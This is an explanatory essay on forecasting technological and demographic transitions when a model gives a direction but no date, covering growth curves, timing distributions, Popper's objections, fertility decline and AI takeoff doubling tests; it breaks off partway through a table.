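# Forecasting technological transitions when the model gives a direction but no date or end state

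## The parts of a claim about long-run change

A technological transition is a lasting change in how people live that follows from a change in what they can make or do. Examples include the spread of farming about ten thousand years ago and the Industrial Revolution. Economists, demographers and philosophers build models of such changes, some from historical data and some from general argument. Many of these models give good reasons to think a society is heading in a particular direction, but little or no help in predicting when it will get there or what it will be like once it does.

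We can know an outcome without knowing every step on the way to it. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the example of a traveller whose location is hard to predict an hour into her journey, but who will predictably be at her destination after five. The analogy is imperfect because civilisations, unlike the traveller, have no timetable.

### Four things a model may fix or leave open

A full account of a transition has four parts. The *direction* is the way some variable tends to move, and a statement of direction without a date is a *directional claim*. The *mechanism* is the causal process said to drive the change. The *timing* is when the change happens, if it does. The *end state* is the condition the transition leads to. Evidence for one part does not necessarily support the others.

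The direction of change in birth rates is very well documented. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, put the world average at about 5 children per woman in 1950 and a little above 2 today, and they report that where women's lifetime birth rates have fallen low, they have not rebounded. This decline is the later part of the demographic transition, the passage from high birth and death rates to low ones. Its mechanism is much less well understood. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick fitted a model to 236 countries and found downward country-specific trends in 219 of them, none levelling off. In the abstract carried by Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they conclude that none of the usual explanations accounts for the pattern and offer "modernity itself" as a conjecture. The end state is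 also uncertain. In their concluding remarks, reposted by Sawyer (2026) in *New Paper*, they say they do not know whether birth rates will recover, though their best guess is a small rebound and not much more.

A directional claim also has to specify its variable, because related variables can move in opposite directions. Over the past fifty years, births per woman have fallen while the world's population has kept growing. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* explains that the population is still growing because large generations born decades ago are now having children and older people are living longer.

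For world output, the mechanism of change is clearer than the end state. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, covers gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The larger the economy has become, the faster it has grown on average. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while early doublings surely took millennia.

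He proposes that investment in technology speeds up growth with no outside push, and a toy calculation shows how. Start an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles what the economy gets from them, so output rises from 1 to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation each input gains four units instead of one, rising from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36.

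Roodman leaves open how such a process ends. When he added natural resources that the economy could deplete, the same model took off and then collapsed. He reads his results "directionally", as a sign that the human system tends to diverge, whether into explosion, implosion or some mix of the two. The mechanism does not settle the date either. He ran twenty simulated histories from the same starting point in 10,000 BCE, with random shocks along the way. One had exploded by 3000 BCE, while others still had not by 5000 CE.

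Bostrom's own directional claim, the Technological Completion Conjecture, is broader than either of these and contains no numbers. "If scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", he conjectures, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The conjecture covers only worlds in which the effort goes on, so it would still stand if humanity gave up research for good or died out. It is not trivially true, and Bostrom names two ways it could be false. Some physically possible capability might be so hard to develop that no amount of effort would ever reach it, or people might go on doing research forever and never develop some technology that they could have developed.

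Bostrom compares research to sand poured into a large box. Where the sand falls determines which corner fills first, but if the pouring continues, the whole box fills. The analogy doesn't specify how fast the sand is poured or which corner fills first, so it gives neither dates nor a fixed order. The end state of society is also open, because a society may not use a capability it has. He describes four families of futures: extinction, recurrent collapse (civilisation repeatedly falls and rebuilds), a plateau, and "posthumanity", in which basic features of human life, such as its length, have changed radically. The conjecture does not determine which will occur, although extinction would make its condition, that research continues, false.

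### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

When Roodman writes that the economy has accelerated, he means that its percentage growth rate has risen, and he warns readers not to confuse this with exponential growth. *Exponential growth* is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes equally long. Something that grows at 3.5% a year doubles about every twenty years, however large it gets. Under *hyperbolic growth*, the percentage rate rises with size. In the simplest version, doubling the size doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. In the table, two quantities start at 1 and take 40 years to double for the first time.

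| Size reached | Exponential: years for this doubling | Exponential: year reached | Hyperbolic: years for this doubling | Hyperbolic: year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 8 | 40 | 120 | 10 | 70 |
| 16 | 40 | 160 | 5 | 75 |
| 32 | 40 | 200 | 2.5 | 77.5 |
| 64 | 40 | 240 | 1.25 | 78.75 |

The last column never gets past year 80. The intervals 40, 20, 10, 5 and so on add up to less than 80 however many of them there are, so infinitely many doublings fit into 80 years and the formula reaches infinity at year 80. No real population or economy can become infinite, so a hyperbolic curve must fail before its final date, even if it has matched the record perfectly until then.

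Exponential and hyperbolic growth are hard to tell apart early on. At year 20 the exponential quantity is 1.41 and the hyperbolic one is 1.33, and the error in rough historical estimates could easily be larger than that difference. *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) contains the best-known hyperbolic fit, an equation for world population in which each doubling takes about half of the time left before the population becomes infinite.

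### Probabilities spread over dates

A forecaster who is unsure when a transition will happen can give a *timing distribution*, which spreads probability over the possible arrival dates and "never". The following example is an invented forecast for an unnamed transition, made at the start of 2026.

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2035 | 10% | 10% |
| 2036–2045 | 25% | 35% |
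| 2046–2055 | 15% | 50% |
| 2056–2075 | 15% | 65% |
| 2076–2125 | 10% | 75% |
| After 2125 | 5% | 80% |
| Never | 20% | 100% |

The *median* is the date by which the running total reaches one half, here the end of 2055. The *mode* is the most likely time of arrival, here the decade 2036–2045, which is the row with the most probability per year. The two often differ because arrival can be very late but cannot be earlier than now. An *80% interval* leaves out 10% of the probability at each end. Here it starts at the end of 2035 and has no end date, because 20% of the probability is assigned to "never".

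A forecaster who quotes a closing date for such a distribution has probably dropped the last row and rescaled the rest, so the forecast covers only futures in which the transition arrives. If probability is spread evenly within each row, the median for those futures is 2049 and the 80% interval runs from 2033 to 2110. This is a legitimate answer to a different question, but dropping the row moves the median by nearly seven years, and a reader who doesn't know which question the forecaster answered will misjudge the forecast by that much.

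The same table illustrates three more terms. The *hazard rate* is the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. For 2036–2045 it is 25% divided by the 90% chance that the transition has not happened before then, or about 28%. A *prior* is the probability assigned before seeing a given piece of evidence. Here the prior that the transition will ever happen is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The probability of seeing no transition by the end of 2055 is 37.5% if the transition will happen some day and 100% if it never will, so the ratio is 0.375.

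Multiplying the prior odds of 4 by the likelihood ratio of 0.375 gives new odds of 1.5, so after thirty years without the transition the forecaster should lower the probability that it ever comes from 80% to 60%. The main reason to reserve some probability for "never" is to make this update possible. Otherwise the prior odds would be infinite, no number of decades without the transition could reduce them, and the forecaster could only keep moving the date. Bostrom notes something like this in predictions of a "singularity", an abrupt transformation brought about by machine intelligence. Its expected date had receded by roughly a year per year. I. J. Good, writing in 1965, expected it before 2000; Vernor Vinge, in 1993, before 2023; and Ray Kurzweil, in 2005, by 2045.

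Roodman's model gives a probability distribution for the timing of an economic explosion. Run forward from 2019, it puts the median year at 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the probability that no explosion ever comes at 1 in 10^69. Roodman does not offer that last figure as his own belief. It allows for random shocks and imprecision in the fitted parameters but, as he states in a footnote, not for uncertainty about the model's structure. Even a small allowance for *model error*, the possibility that the model itself is wrong, greatly raises this probability. Suppose a reader gives the model an 80% chance of being right in structure and thinks that, if it is wrong, there is an even chance that no explosion ever comes. The probability of no explosion is then 10%, almost all of it from the chance that the model is wrong. Growth since 1990 gives some reason for such an allowance,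 because it has been slower and steadier than the model would predict from the history before it.

### Projection and forecast

A *projection* works out what would follow if a stated assumption held. A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen. The full title of *Doomsday* includes a date, Friday 13 November 2026, and according to its subtitle, human population will approach infinity on that day "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". This is valid as a projection, because the date follows from the fitted curve, but the condition did not hold. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote, and dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, published in July 2026, gives the UN's estimate of the current population as about 8.3 billion.

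The "if" is harder to find in the body of the paper. Von Foerster and colleagues write that they can "predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and conclude "with considerable confidence" that technology will keep pace with population for at least three more generations. Roodman thinks they were writing tongue in cheek, and their choice of a Friday the 13th supports his reading. Even so, both statements are forecasts, and events have gone against the first.

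Conditional population projections are still reported as forecasts. The UN's medium projection has the world's population peaking at 10.29 billion in 2084 and its low variant at 8.95 billion in 2053, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, according to Qazinform, expect a peak of around nine billion in about 2056 if current trends continue. These figures do not contradict one another, since each rests on its own assumption about births, but dpa-AFX reports the UN's medium figure as what will happen. In some places, recent birth counts already cast doubt on the assumptions behind that figure. Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı* compares the UN's 2024 projection of about 1,046,000 births in Türkiye in 2026 with the national count of 895,374 for 2025.

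To turn a projection into a forecast, someone has to estimate how likely its assumption is to hold. Suppose a demographer's projection gives a 90% chance of a peak before 2060 if current trends hold into the 2050s. She thinks the trends have a 60% chance of holding, and that a peak before 2060 is 20% likely if they don't. Her forecast of a peak before 2060 is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%.

A forecaster who has a direction but no date must first judge whether the direction can be known on its own. The next steps are to word the claim so that it can fail, fit growth curves to the long-run record, set a starting estimate for timing, and model the mechanism and whatever might delay it. The forecaster then has to combine models and expert judgments into one distribution, decide which evidence should change it, score forecasts before the outcome is known, and act while the date is still uncertain.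 The last step is to say how much a direction without a date can support.

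## Judging whether a direction can be known without a date

It is possible to be confident that something will happen without knowing when, because the two judgments depend on different quantities. Suppose that each year a society has a 3% chance of reaching some outcome and a 0.5% chance of permanently losing the ability to reach it. Success is six times as likely as failure in every year, so the chance that success comes first is six in seven, or 86%. If it does come, the median wait is about 20 years. Dividing both yearly chances by ten leaves the chance of success at 86% but raises the median wait to almost 200 years.

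So a forecaster needs only the ratio between the two chances to predict the direction, but needs the chances themselves to predict the date. An undated claim is reasonable if there are grounds for the ratio that don't depend on the pace. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper makes the best-known argument that nobody has such grounds for human history.

### Popper's objections

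Popper uses "historicism" to mean the belief that history moves by fixed laws towards a definite end. His main target was Marxism. According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, Marxism holds that the laws of economics guarantee that capitalism will suffer worsening crises until socialism replaces it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thinks scientific predictions are typically conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". An astronomer can predict an eclipse unconditionally by combining conditional predictions, derived from the laws of motion, with a statement that the conditions hold. She can do this far in advance because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Human society has none of these properties, so Popper thinks nobody can make the same kind of unconditional prediction about it.

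This objection works well against the claim that socialism is bound to come. It is much weaker against a conditional claim, such as Bostrom's conjecture about technology, which covers only worlds where research continues. A forecaster who wants an unconditional forecast can assign a probability to the condition instead of asserting that it holds. That probability will be hard to estimate, partly because every event has an indefinitely large number of prior conditions. Historians pick out a few of them as causes once they know what happened, which a forecaster can't do. She should list the conditions she can think of and leave some probability for those she can't.

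Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, points out that the longer the term of an estimate, the more likely it is that its conditions will change or that some counteracting force will appear. If a trend's conditions have a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that they still hold is 61% after 50 years, 37% after a century and 5% after three centuries. A directional claim without a date faces the same risk, because it has to hold for as long as the outcome takes. A slow process therefore needs very durable conditions, or conditions that tend to return after they fail.

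Popper's next objection is that human history has happened only once. In passages that Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints, he allows that someone might correctly guess a law of development from a single case. But scientists have to test a law on new cases, and there aren't any for human history. He writes that however carefully we watch one caterpillar, we won't learn that it will turn into a butterfly.

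Anyone who has watched other caterpillars can predict the butterfly quite well, so one reply to Popper is to ask whether the process in question has run more than once. Roodman's model of world output draws on twelve thousand years of data, but all of it comes from one world economy, so Popper's objection applies almost unchanged. By contrast, falling birth rates have a separate record in each of more than 200 countries.

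Popper's third objection is that people mistake trends for laws. A law holds in every case, so any thread that can carry only one pound will snap under two. A trend is only a statement about what has happened in some place over some period, and it lasts as long as the conditions behind it do. His example is the accumulation of "means of production", Marx's term for things like factories and machines. He writes that we should hardly expect it to continue in a population that is shrinking rapidly. That case was hypothetical when he wrote, but many demographers now expect the world's population, whose growth von Foerster had projected to infinity, to shrink within the century.

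I don't see how a forecaster can escape this objection by giving probabilities. If she has extrapolated a trend without knowing what sustains it, calling the result "80% likely" doesn't supply that knowledge. Popper does accept that some trends are explained, meaning that we know the conditions they depend on. To find those conditions, he recommends repeatedly trying to imagine circumstances in which the trend would disappear.

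The last objection concerns knowledge, and it is the most direct challenge to forecasts of technology. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no society can scientifically predict what it will know in future, because predicting a discovery would mean having already made it. He concluded that no society can predict its own history, but he limited that conclusion. *The Poverty of Historicism*, in a passage quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, rules out predicting developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them, and it still allows social theories to be tested by conditional prediction.

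The argument shows that nobody can know the content of a discovery in advance, but people may still be able to estimate whether one will come. A chemist cannot name the next useful antibiotic, but she can count the laboratories looking for one, check how often such searches have succeeded, and give odds that one of them will succeed within twenty years. The argument is harder to answer when it concerns discoveries that nobody is looking for. A cheap treatment that extended women's fertile years by two decades might reverse the fall in births, but a demographer has no record from which to estimate the chance of one.

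Understanding Society (2009), a blog on the philosophy of social science, defends predictions of limited outcomes if they start from known causes and give a range of possibilities with probabilities. It rejects any attempt to forecast the total state of a society. This distinction is about right. A directional claim that states its conditions can meet the standard for limited predictions, but a description of the end state usually can't.

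### Reasons to expect a direction

A trend needs an explanation, and a good one shows why the trend continues even though people have reasons to resist it. One candidate is selection among competing societies. The political scientist Allan Dafoe uses it to defend a form of technological determinism, the view that technology has tendencies of its own and shapes societies. He calls his theory military–economic adaptationism. Societies can choose their technologies freely, but economic and military competition favors some choices over others. Societies that choose badly lose ground to their rivals or copy them, so the range of surviving choices narrows.

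Selection can give a direction without a date. Suppose that societies with some new technology produce 1% of world output and grow at 2% a year, while the rest grow at 1%. The adopters will produce half of world output after about 466 years. If their advantage is only a tenth of a percentage point, they will still reach half, but after about 4,640 years. The date depends on the size of the advantage, but the direction depends only on whether it is positive, which historians can often judge with much more confidence.

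Dafoe limits this claim to certain conditions, most prominently the scale of analysis. Competitive pressure may dominate across many societies and several centuries, but someone studying one factory or weapons programme over ten years will mostly see people making choices that could have gone otherwise. The argument also depends on competition continuing. The pressure would disappear if rivals agreed to do without a technology and could check on one another, or if there were a single world government. Selection favours whatever makes a society strong, which may not make its members better off, so it doesn't support a general claim that life improves.

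Ratchets give a different reason to expect a direction. A change acts as a ratchet if it alters people's circumstances so that going back is harder than never starting would have been. Farming feeds many more people on the same land than foraging does. Once the population has grown to match, a return to foraging would starve most of them, even if their ancestors lived better as foragers. A ratchet doesn't explain why the first step happens, but it makes steps backward rarer than steps forward, which may be enough to produce a direction over a long period.

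The large generations already born act as a temporary ratchet on population. According to the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, the number of women aged 15 to 49 will rise from nearly 2 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s. The UN attributes 79% of the population growth it projects up to 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to today's youthful age structure. So a demographer can be fairly sure that population will grow for some decades even if births per woman keep falling. Baq.kz's *Әлем қартайып бара ма?* reports a similar estimate from the Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation: of 121 countries and areas with fertility at or below replacement, 58 will have more people in 2050 than now. But this effect will eventually end, and smaller generations of mothers will then push population down.

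For technology, the usual evidence is that different people keep inventing the same thing. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent in 1876 hours ahead of Elisha Gray, and *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* adds the light bulb, the integrated circuit and the jet engine. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010), a technology writer, says the list covers 1420 to 1901 and repeats two of its examples, the steamboat, to which five men had claims, and the electric railway, where at least six said they had independently applied electricity to railways. Ogburn and Thomas suggest that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

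They called an invention "inevitable" only once its preconditions were in place, and they did not think anyone could know the inventions in advance. According to *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the preconditions are that the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and that an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem.

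The count of 148 is weaker evidence than it looks. Ogburn and Thomas collected inventions that people had made more than once, so we can't tell from their list what share of all inventions these were. The number also depends on how broadly one defines an invention. Five inventors are counted for "the steamboat", though perhaps no two of them used the same arrangement of boiler and paddles. Most of the inventors also lived in a world connected by journals, letters and imported machines, so they may have reached the same inventions more through shared information than through any necessity in the technology.

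Chance alone can also produce many duplicates. Suppose there are 560 possible inventions, all equally ready, and 560 successful attempts, each of which lands on one of them at random. On average, about 148 inventions will be made more than once, which matches the 1922 list. About 206 will be made once, and about 206 won't be made at all. So a long list of duplicates can exist even when many inventions have been missed. But after two more rounds of 560 attempts, only about 28 inventions will still be missing. The example supports Bostrom's picture of sand slowly filling a box, as long as the attempts continue and no invention is far harder to reach than the rest.

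Societies that had no contact with one another would be a better test. *Progression of the Inevitable* claims that technologies appeared in a similar order on different continents in ancient times, when little or no news travelled between them. If that is right, it is stronger evidence than another hundred duplicate inventions in Europe, because copying can't explain it. It would still be evidence for an order of development, with very little bearing on the speed.

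### The demographic transition as a test

The theory of the demographic transition has had one of the hardest tests of any directional claim in social science. *The demographic transition revisited* follows convention in tracing the theory's first definition to a 1945 article by Frank Notestein. According to the theory, modern conditions lower the death rate, population grows quickly while births stay high, and couples later have fewer children, until births and deaths are both low. At the time, only Europe and overseas countries with populations of European origin had been through this. About 70% of the world's people still lived with high mortality and high fertility, so most of the world could provide new cases to test the theory, which Popper said a theory of history could never have.

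To date the start of a fertility transition, demographers need a definition of it. *Fertility Determinants* describes the usual one, in which the transition starts when married couples adopt practices to stop having children once they reach the number they want, before the woman's fertile years end. Birth rates may be higher or lower before this change in behaviour for other reasons, such as the age at which people marry.

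In the 1960s and 1970s the demographer Ansley Coale and his colleagues at Princeton tried to find out what had triggered the fertility decline in Europe. Their European Fertility Project assembled figures on fertility and marriage for more than 600 provinces. If the theory worked like the thread in Popper's example, each province should have started its decline on reaching some threshold of income, schooling or urban life. Guinnane, Okun and Trussell, in *What Do We Know About the Timing of Fertility Transitions in Europe?*, report that the project instead suggested the decline came at almost the same time in very different economic and social conditions. Many readers took this as evidence that the idea of limiting births had spread from place to place, more or less regardless of how developed each place was.

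Guinnane and colleagues dispute the dates themselves. They show that the project's main measure, an index of fertility within marriage, may fail to detect the start of a decline. Suppose couples in a province have eight children on average, until one couple in ten decides to stop at five. The average falls from 8 to 7.7, a drop of less than 4%, which a few good harvests could hide. If the change began among townspeople or the better educated, the index would miss the link with development that the project's researchers were looking for. Economists have since found other statistical problems in the project's methods and give economic and social conditions a larger role.

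After decades of work, researchers have not agreed on a threshold, or on a start date for the transition even in the continent with the best records. A forecaster in 1945 who waited for the mechanism to be settled would have missed a decline in fertility that soon appeared in most of the world. Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* reports that world fertility was four children per woman in the mid-1970s, and UN figures put it at 3.3 in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024. A generation roughly replaces itself at 2.1 births per woman. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026) reports UN figures showing that 131 of 237 countries and areas, with about 68% of the world's people, are below that level.

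The pace of fertility decline has varied widely. Sözcü reports that fertility fell as far in seven years in China as it did in about 35 in India. It fell in both countries, but the speed depended a good deal on politics, since China's government had begun family planning in the 1970s and introduced its one-child policy in 1980. In the Philippines, according to *UN agency* (2026), national surveys show a fall from 2.7 children per woman in 2017 to 1.9 in 2022 and 1.7 in 2025. The UN's own table for 2026 still lists the country at 1.9.

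### Where the fall stops

In Notestein's outline, births and deaths eventually settle at low levels, but this prediction has held up poorly for births. The demographer Tomas Frejka followed women by year of birth and counted how many children they had over their lives. He found four distinct paths, none of which ended at a stable low level. Completed family size fluctuated widely in Western countries, while in southern Europe it fell almost without interruption.

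The level at which fertility stops falling matters a great deal, because small differences compound with each generation. The table shows what would follow if a country's birth rate stayed at its latest level, assuming a replacement rate of 2.1 and no migration. The Singapore figure comes from АПН's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026), which gives the rate ten years earlier as 1.24.

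| Country, 2025 | Births per woman | Size of the next generation, from 1,000 | Size after three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 1.7 | 810 | 531 |
| Türkiye | 1.42 | 676 | 309 |
| Singapore | 0.87 | 414 | 71 |

All three countries fit the claim that fertility falls from high levels to low ones. Over three steps, the size of a generation falls by about half in one case and by more than nine-tenths in another. The theory gives no reason to expect one of these futures over the others, or to rule out a recovery.

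Some researchers argued that fertility rises again once a country becomes rich enough and treats men and women equally enough. In *The Second Demographic Transition Is Here*, the Institute for Family Studies replies that this claim was based almost entirely on the Nordic countries and has failed in longer and more complete data. The institute promotes marriage and family life, so it has a stake in the argument, but its conclusion agrees with Geruso and Spears, who found no rebounds from low lifetime birth rates.

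Recent evidence also weakens the idea that development drives births down. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026) reports from Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's paper that births have been falling in poorer countries and among less educated people, who used to have larger families. The two economists think very rich countries may end up with the world's highest birth rates, and that even those may be below replacement. If so, the downward trend will have continued after its most familiar explanation stopped holding. This should worry anyone who relies on the trend, since a demographer who doesn't know what sustains it can't check whether it is about to end.

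The UN's population projections show how far a dated forecast can move while the direction behind it stays the same. The UN projected falling fertility in both its 2024 edition and the one a decade earlier, but its probability that world population will peak within this century rose from about 30% to 80%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 9 would produce that change, which moves the odds from 7 to 3 against to 4 to 1 in favour. The United Nations' *UN projects world population to peak within this century* (2024) adds that the expected population in 2100 is 6%, or 700 million people, lower than the UN had anticipated ten years before.

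The next revision may also lower the UN's population projections. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected a new edition in July 2026. It thought the UN's figure of 10 billion people in 2060 looked too high given recent births, but it did not expect a revision as extreme as the UN's low-birth scenario. The UN Population Division still presents the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

### A checklist for undated claims

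A forecaster with a directional claim should first count the independent cases behind it. Suppose a variable falls in 90% of countries if the claim is true, and is equally likely to fall or rise if the claim is false. If it falls in all of twenty independent countries, the likelihood ratio is 1.8^20, or more than 100,000. But if the countries copied one another so closely that they amount to three independent cases, the ratio is 1.8^3, or less than 6. The evidence from birth rates is somewhere in between. Countries share television, schooling and contraceptives, which might explain why birth rates declined in so many of them together, and a shared cause could also raise many of those rates together.

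She should then ask whether the mechanism has resumed after past shocks. During the baby boom after the Second World War, births in the United States and several other Western countries rose for more than a decade, then fell again. Someone who looked only at those years would have thought the transition to lower birth rates was over. A mechanism that resumes after wars, slumps and changes of government can support a claim over a long and uncertain wait, even if nobody fully understands it. A trend that has never been through a serious shock gives less assurance, even if it has been smooth.

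The remaining question is what would reverse the trend, and how near those conditions are. Selection is one thing that could reverse the decline in births. If a group that makes up 1% of a generation has four children per woman while everyone else has 1.7, and all its children keep its habits, it will be a majority within six generations. So far children have not kept those habits reliably enough, and Fernández-Villaverde says the decline is happening in conservative and liberal societies and across different religions. Demographers can still watch for such a reversal by comparing how many children people have with how many their parents had.

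| Claim | Independent cases | Mechanism under shocks | Conditions for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births per woman fall from high to low levels | More than 200 countries, not fully separate | Decline resumed after the baby boom; cause disputed | Lasting high-fertility groups; new reproductive technology; unknown causes |
| Continued research yields the important capabilities that are possible | Many duplicate inventions, mostly within one connected community | Many inventors and competing societies can replace one that stops | An end to research or rivalry; capabilities too hard to reach |
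| Growth of world output keeps speeding up | One world economy | Slower and steadier growth since 1990 than Roodman's model implies | Depleted resources; a shrinking population |

By these standards, the fall in births is the best supported of the three and the acceleration of world output is the worst supported, although Roodman explains how growth feeds on itself much more clearly than anyone explains why people have fewer children. A clear mechanism supported by only one case can fail because of something nobody thought to include in the model. I would trust the demographers more than Roodman on the direction, but I wouldn't trust any of them very far on where the fall in births will end.

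## Writing the claim so that it can fail

"Births per woman fall from high levels to low ones" is a well-supported claim, but almost no news could refute it as worded. If births per woman rise for a decade, a defender can call the rise a pause, and if a country stalls at three children per woman, she can say the fall isn't over. To make the claim testable, a forecaster has to specify four things before the evidence comes in: the variable, the threshold, the horizon, and what evidence would count against the claim.

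The forecaster needs to specify the data source along with the variable. A claim that fertility in the Philippines has fallen below 1.8 births per woman is true on the national survey's figure of 1.7 but false on the UN's 1.9. The threshold should lie where people who accept the claim and people who reject it expect different results. Predicting that the world will have more people in 2035 than in 2025 is not a useful test, because the large generations already born make that nearly certain whatever happens to birth rates. The horizon is the date on which someone checks the claim, which can be long before the transition is over. Because a tendency allows exceptions, the forecaster also has to decide in advance how many to accept.

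She might write, "Of the countries where the UN puts fertility below 1.5 today, no more than two will average above 2.1 over any five years before 2050." Three such recoveries would refute the claim. Suppose she gives it a 95% chance of passing if low fertility tends to last, and a 60% chance if it doesn't. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 in favour of the tendency, and a failure has a ratio of 8 against it. She would learn much more from a failure than from a pass, as is common with claims that something will continue.

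### Four forms that need no arrival date

A *rate claim* is about how fast something changes. World output doubled in the nineteen years from 2000 to 2019. Someone who thinks growth is still speeding up can claim that the next doubling will take less time and finish before the end of 2038. That would require average growth of about 3.7% a year. At 3%, the doubling would take more than 23 years and the claim would fail, even though it includes no date for an economic explosion.

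An *order claim* is a claim about which of two events will come first. It can be right or wrong no matter whether the events are ten years away or two hundred.

A *conditional claim* applies only if some condition holds. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* makes one about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. If AGI arrives by 2100, the paper gives a 50% chance that AI will go from being able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to being able to do all of them in under three years, and an 80% chance that this will take under ten. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2100, nobody should count the claim as a success or a failure. The probabilities also depend on which tasks are measured. The paper gives a 25% chance that the change takes less than a year, but only about a 10% chance that AI goes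 from being able to do 20% of AI research to being able to do all of it that quickly.

Bostrom's conjecture about technology is also conditional, but a capability still missing at any given date wouldn't refute it, because a little more research might produce it. A forecaster can draw a testable claim from the conjecture with "theoretical applied science", a method Bostrom recommends that uses established physics and computer simulation to study systems nobody can build yet. She could list twenty capabilities that physics seems to allow, and claim that people will have at least ten of them by 2126 if world spending on research never drops below half of today's level. Being this specific makes the claim testable, but it also means the claim could fail even if the conjecture is true.

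A *bounded claim* gives an earliest or latest date for an event rather than an exact one. "Not before 2040" is false if the event happens in 2035. A single outcome can't refute "By 2100, with probability 80%", because an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. Only a scoring rule applied to many such forecasts can show that the probabilities were bad. Bounded claims also help separate doubt that a technology will ever arrive from doubt that it will arrive soon. Bostrom asks people who think a technology will never arrive whether they mean not even in 200 years, or in 10,000. Many sceptics may only mean that it won't come soon.

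Two bounded claims are comparable only if they cover the same event. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave a 30% chance that humanity would fail to survive the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who put its odds of surviving this century at no better than even. Rees is more pessimistic, since he gives a higher probability of failure over a shorter period. Bostrom's own figure, at least 25%, is hard to rank against either because it has no time limit and covers any disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, including ones that people survive.

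Readers also need to know exactly which event is being forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel of AI scientists, economists, forecasters and others that the institute surveys about AI every month. At least one question asked panellists what their colleagues would say about AI in 2030, so the answers were forecasts of the panel's opinion. According to *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the same panel, the institute corrected a report that had presented the result as a plain probability. The average expert had expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario. An expert could be confident in that figure and still think those colleagues would almost certainly be wrong.

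### The doubling-order test

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a claim about the order of events that people still debate. He expected world output to double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He called this a "slow takeoff" and thought an eight-year doubling would likewise come before a two-year one.

The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise any one-year doubling would make the claim true, because output would also at least double over a four-year period containing that year, unless it shrank over the other three years.

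If the four-year doubling comes first, the world will have had four years of growth averaging 19% a year, about five times the pace of 2000 to 2019, before anything more extreme happens. Governments and companies would have some time to see what was happening and react. The doubling wouldn't show that AI had caused it, or that a one-year doubling would follow.

If the one-year doubling comes first, forecasters will have had much less warning from economic statistics. It would also be evidence against the simple hyperbolic curve, in which a four-year doubling and a two-year doubling come before a one-year doubling. A forecaster who fits such a curve to history must therefore agree with Christiano's prediction in this test, whatever date the curve gives.

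It is also possible that neither doubling ever happens, because growth never gets that fast or because civilisation ends while growth is still ordinary. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone before it has much effect on the economy can't express that view through this test, so both sides should agree beforehand that such an outcome voids the test.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same four-to-one rule to estimates of past world output. It found two apparent cases in which output doubled without first having doubled over a period at most four times as long. The clearer case is the doubling from 4000 to 3000 BC, before which output had never doubled in 4,000 years or less. The other is the doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC, roughly when farming began, which is less clear because the records are sparse. On these figures, the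 Industrial Revolution counts as gradual. A one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it would be the first such break in about five thousand years, although the early estimates are so rough that the two exceptions could be errors.

The test measures output, which may be a poor guide to technology. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that AI could improve steadily for years while adding little to the world economy, and then come to dominate it very quickly. A reply, evidently by Christiano, responds with a simple model in which AI can replace people perfectly, so world output is human output plus AI output. The table extends the reply's calculation to other growth rates, holding human output at 100.

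| AI output multiplies each year by | World output when the first one-year doubling starts | World output four years earlier | Growth over those four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 300 | 105 | 2.85 times |
| 3 | 200 | 101 | 1.98 times |
| 4 | 150 | 100 | 1.50 times |

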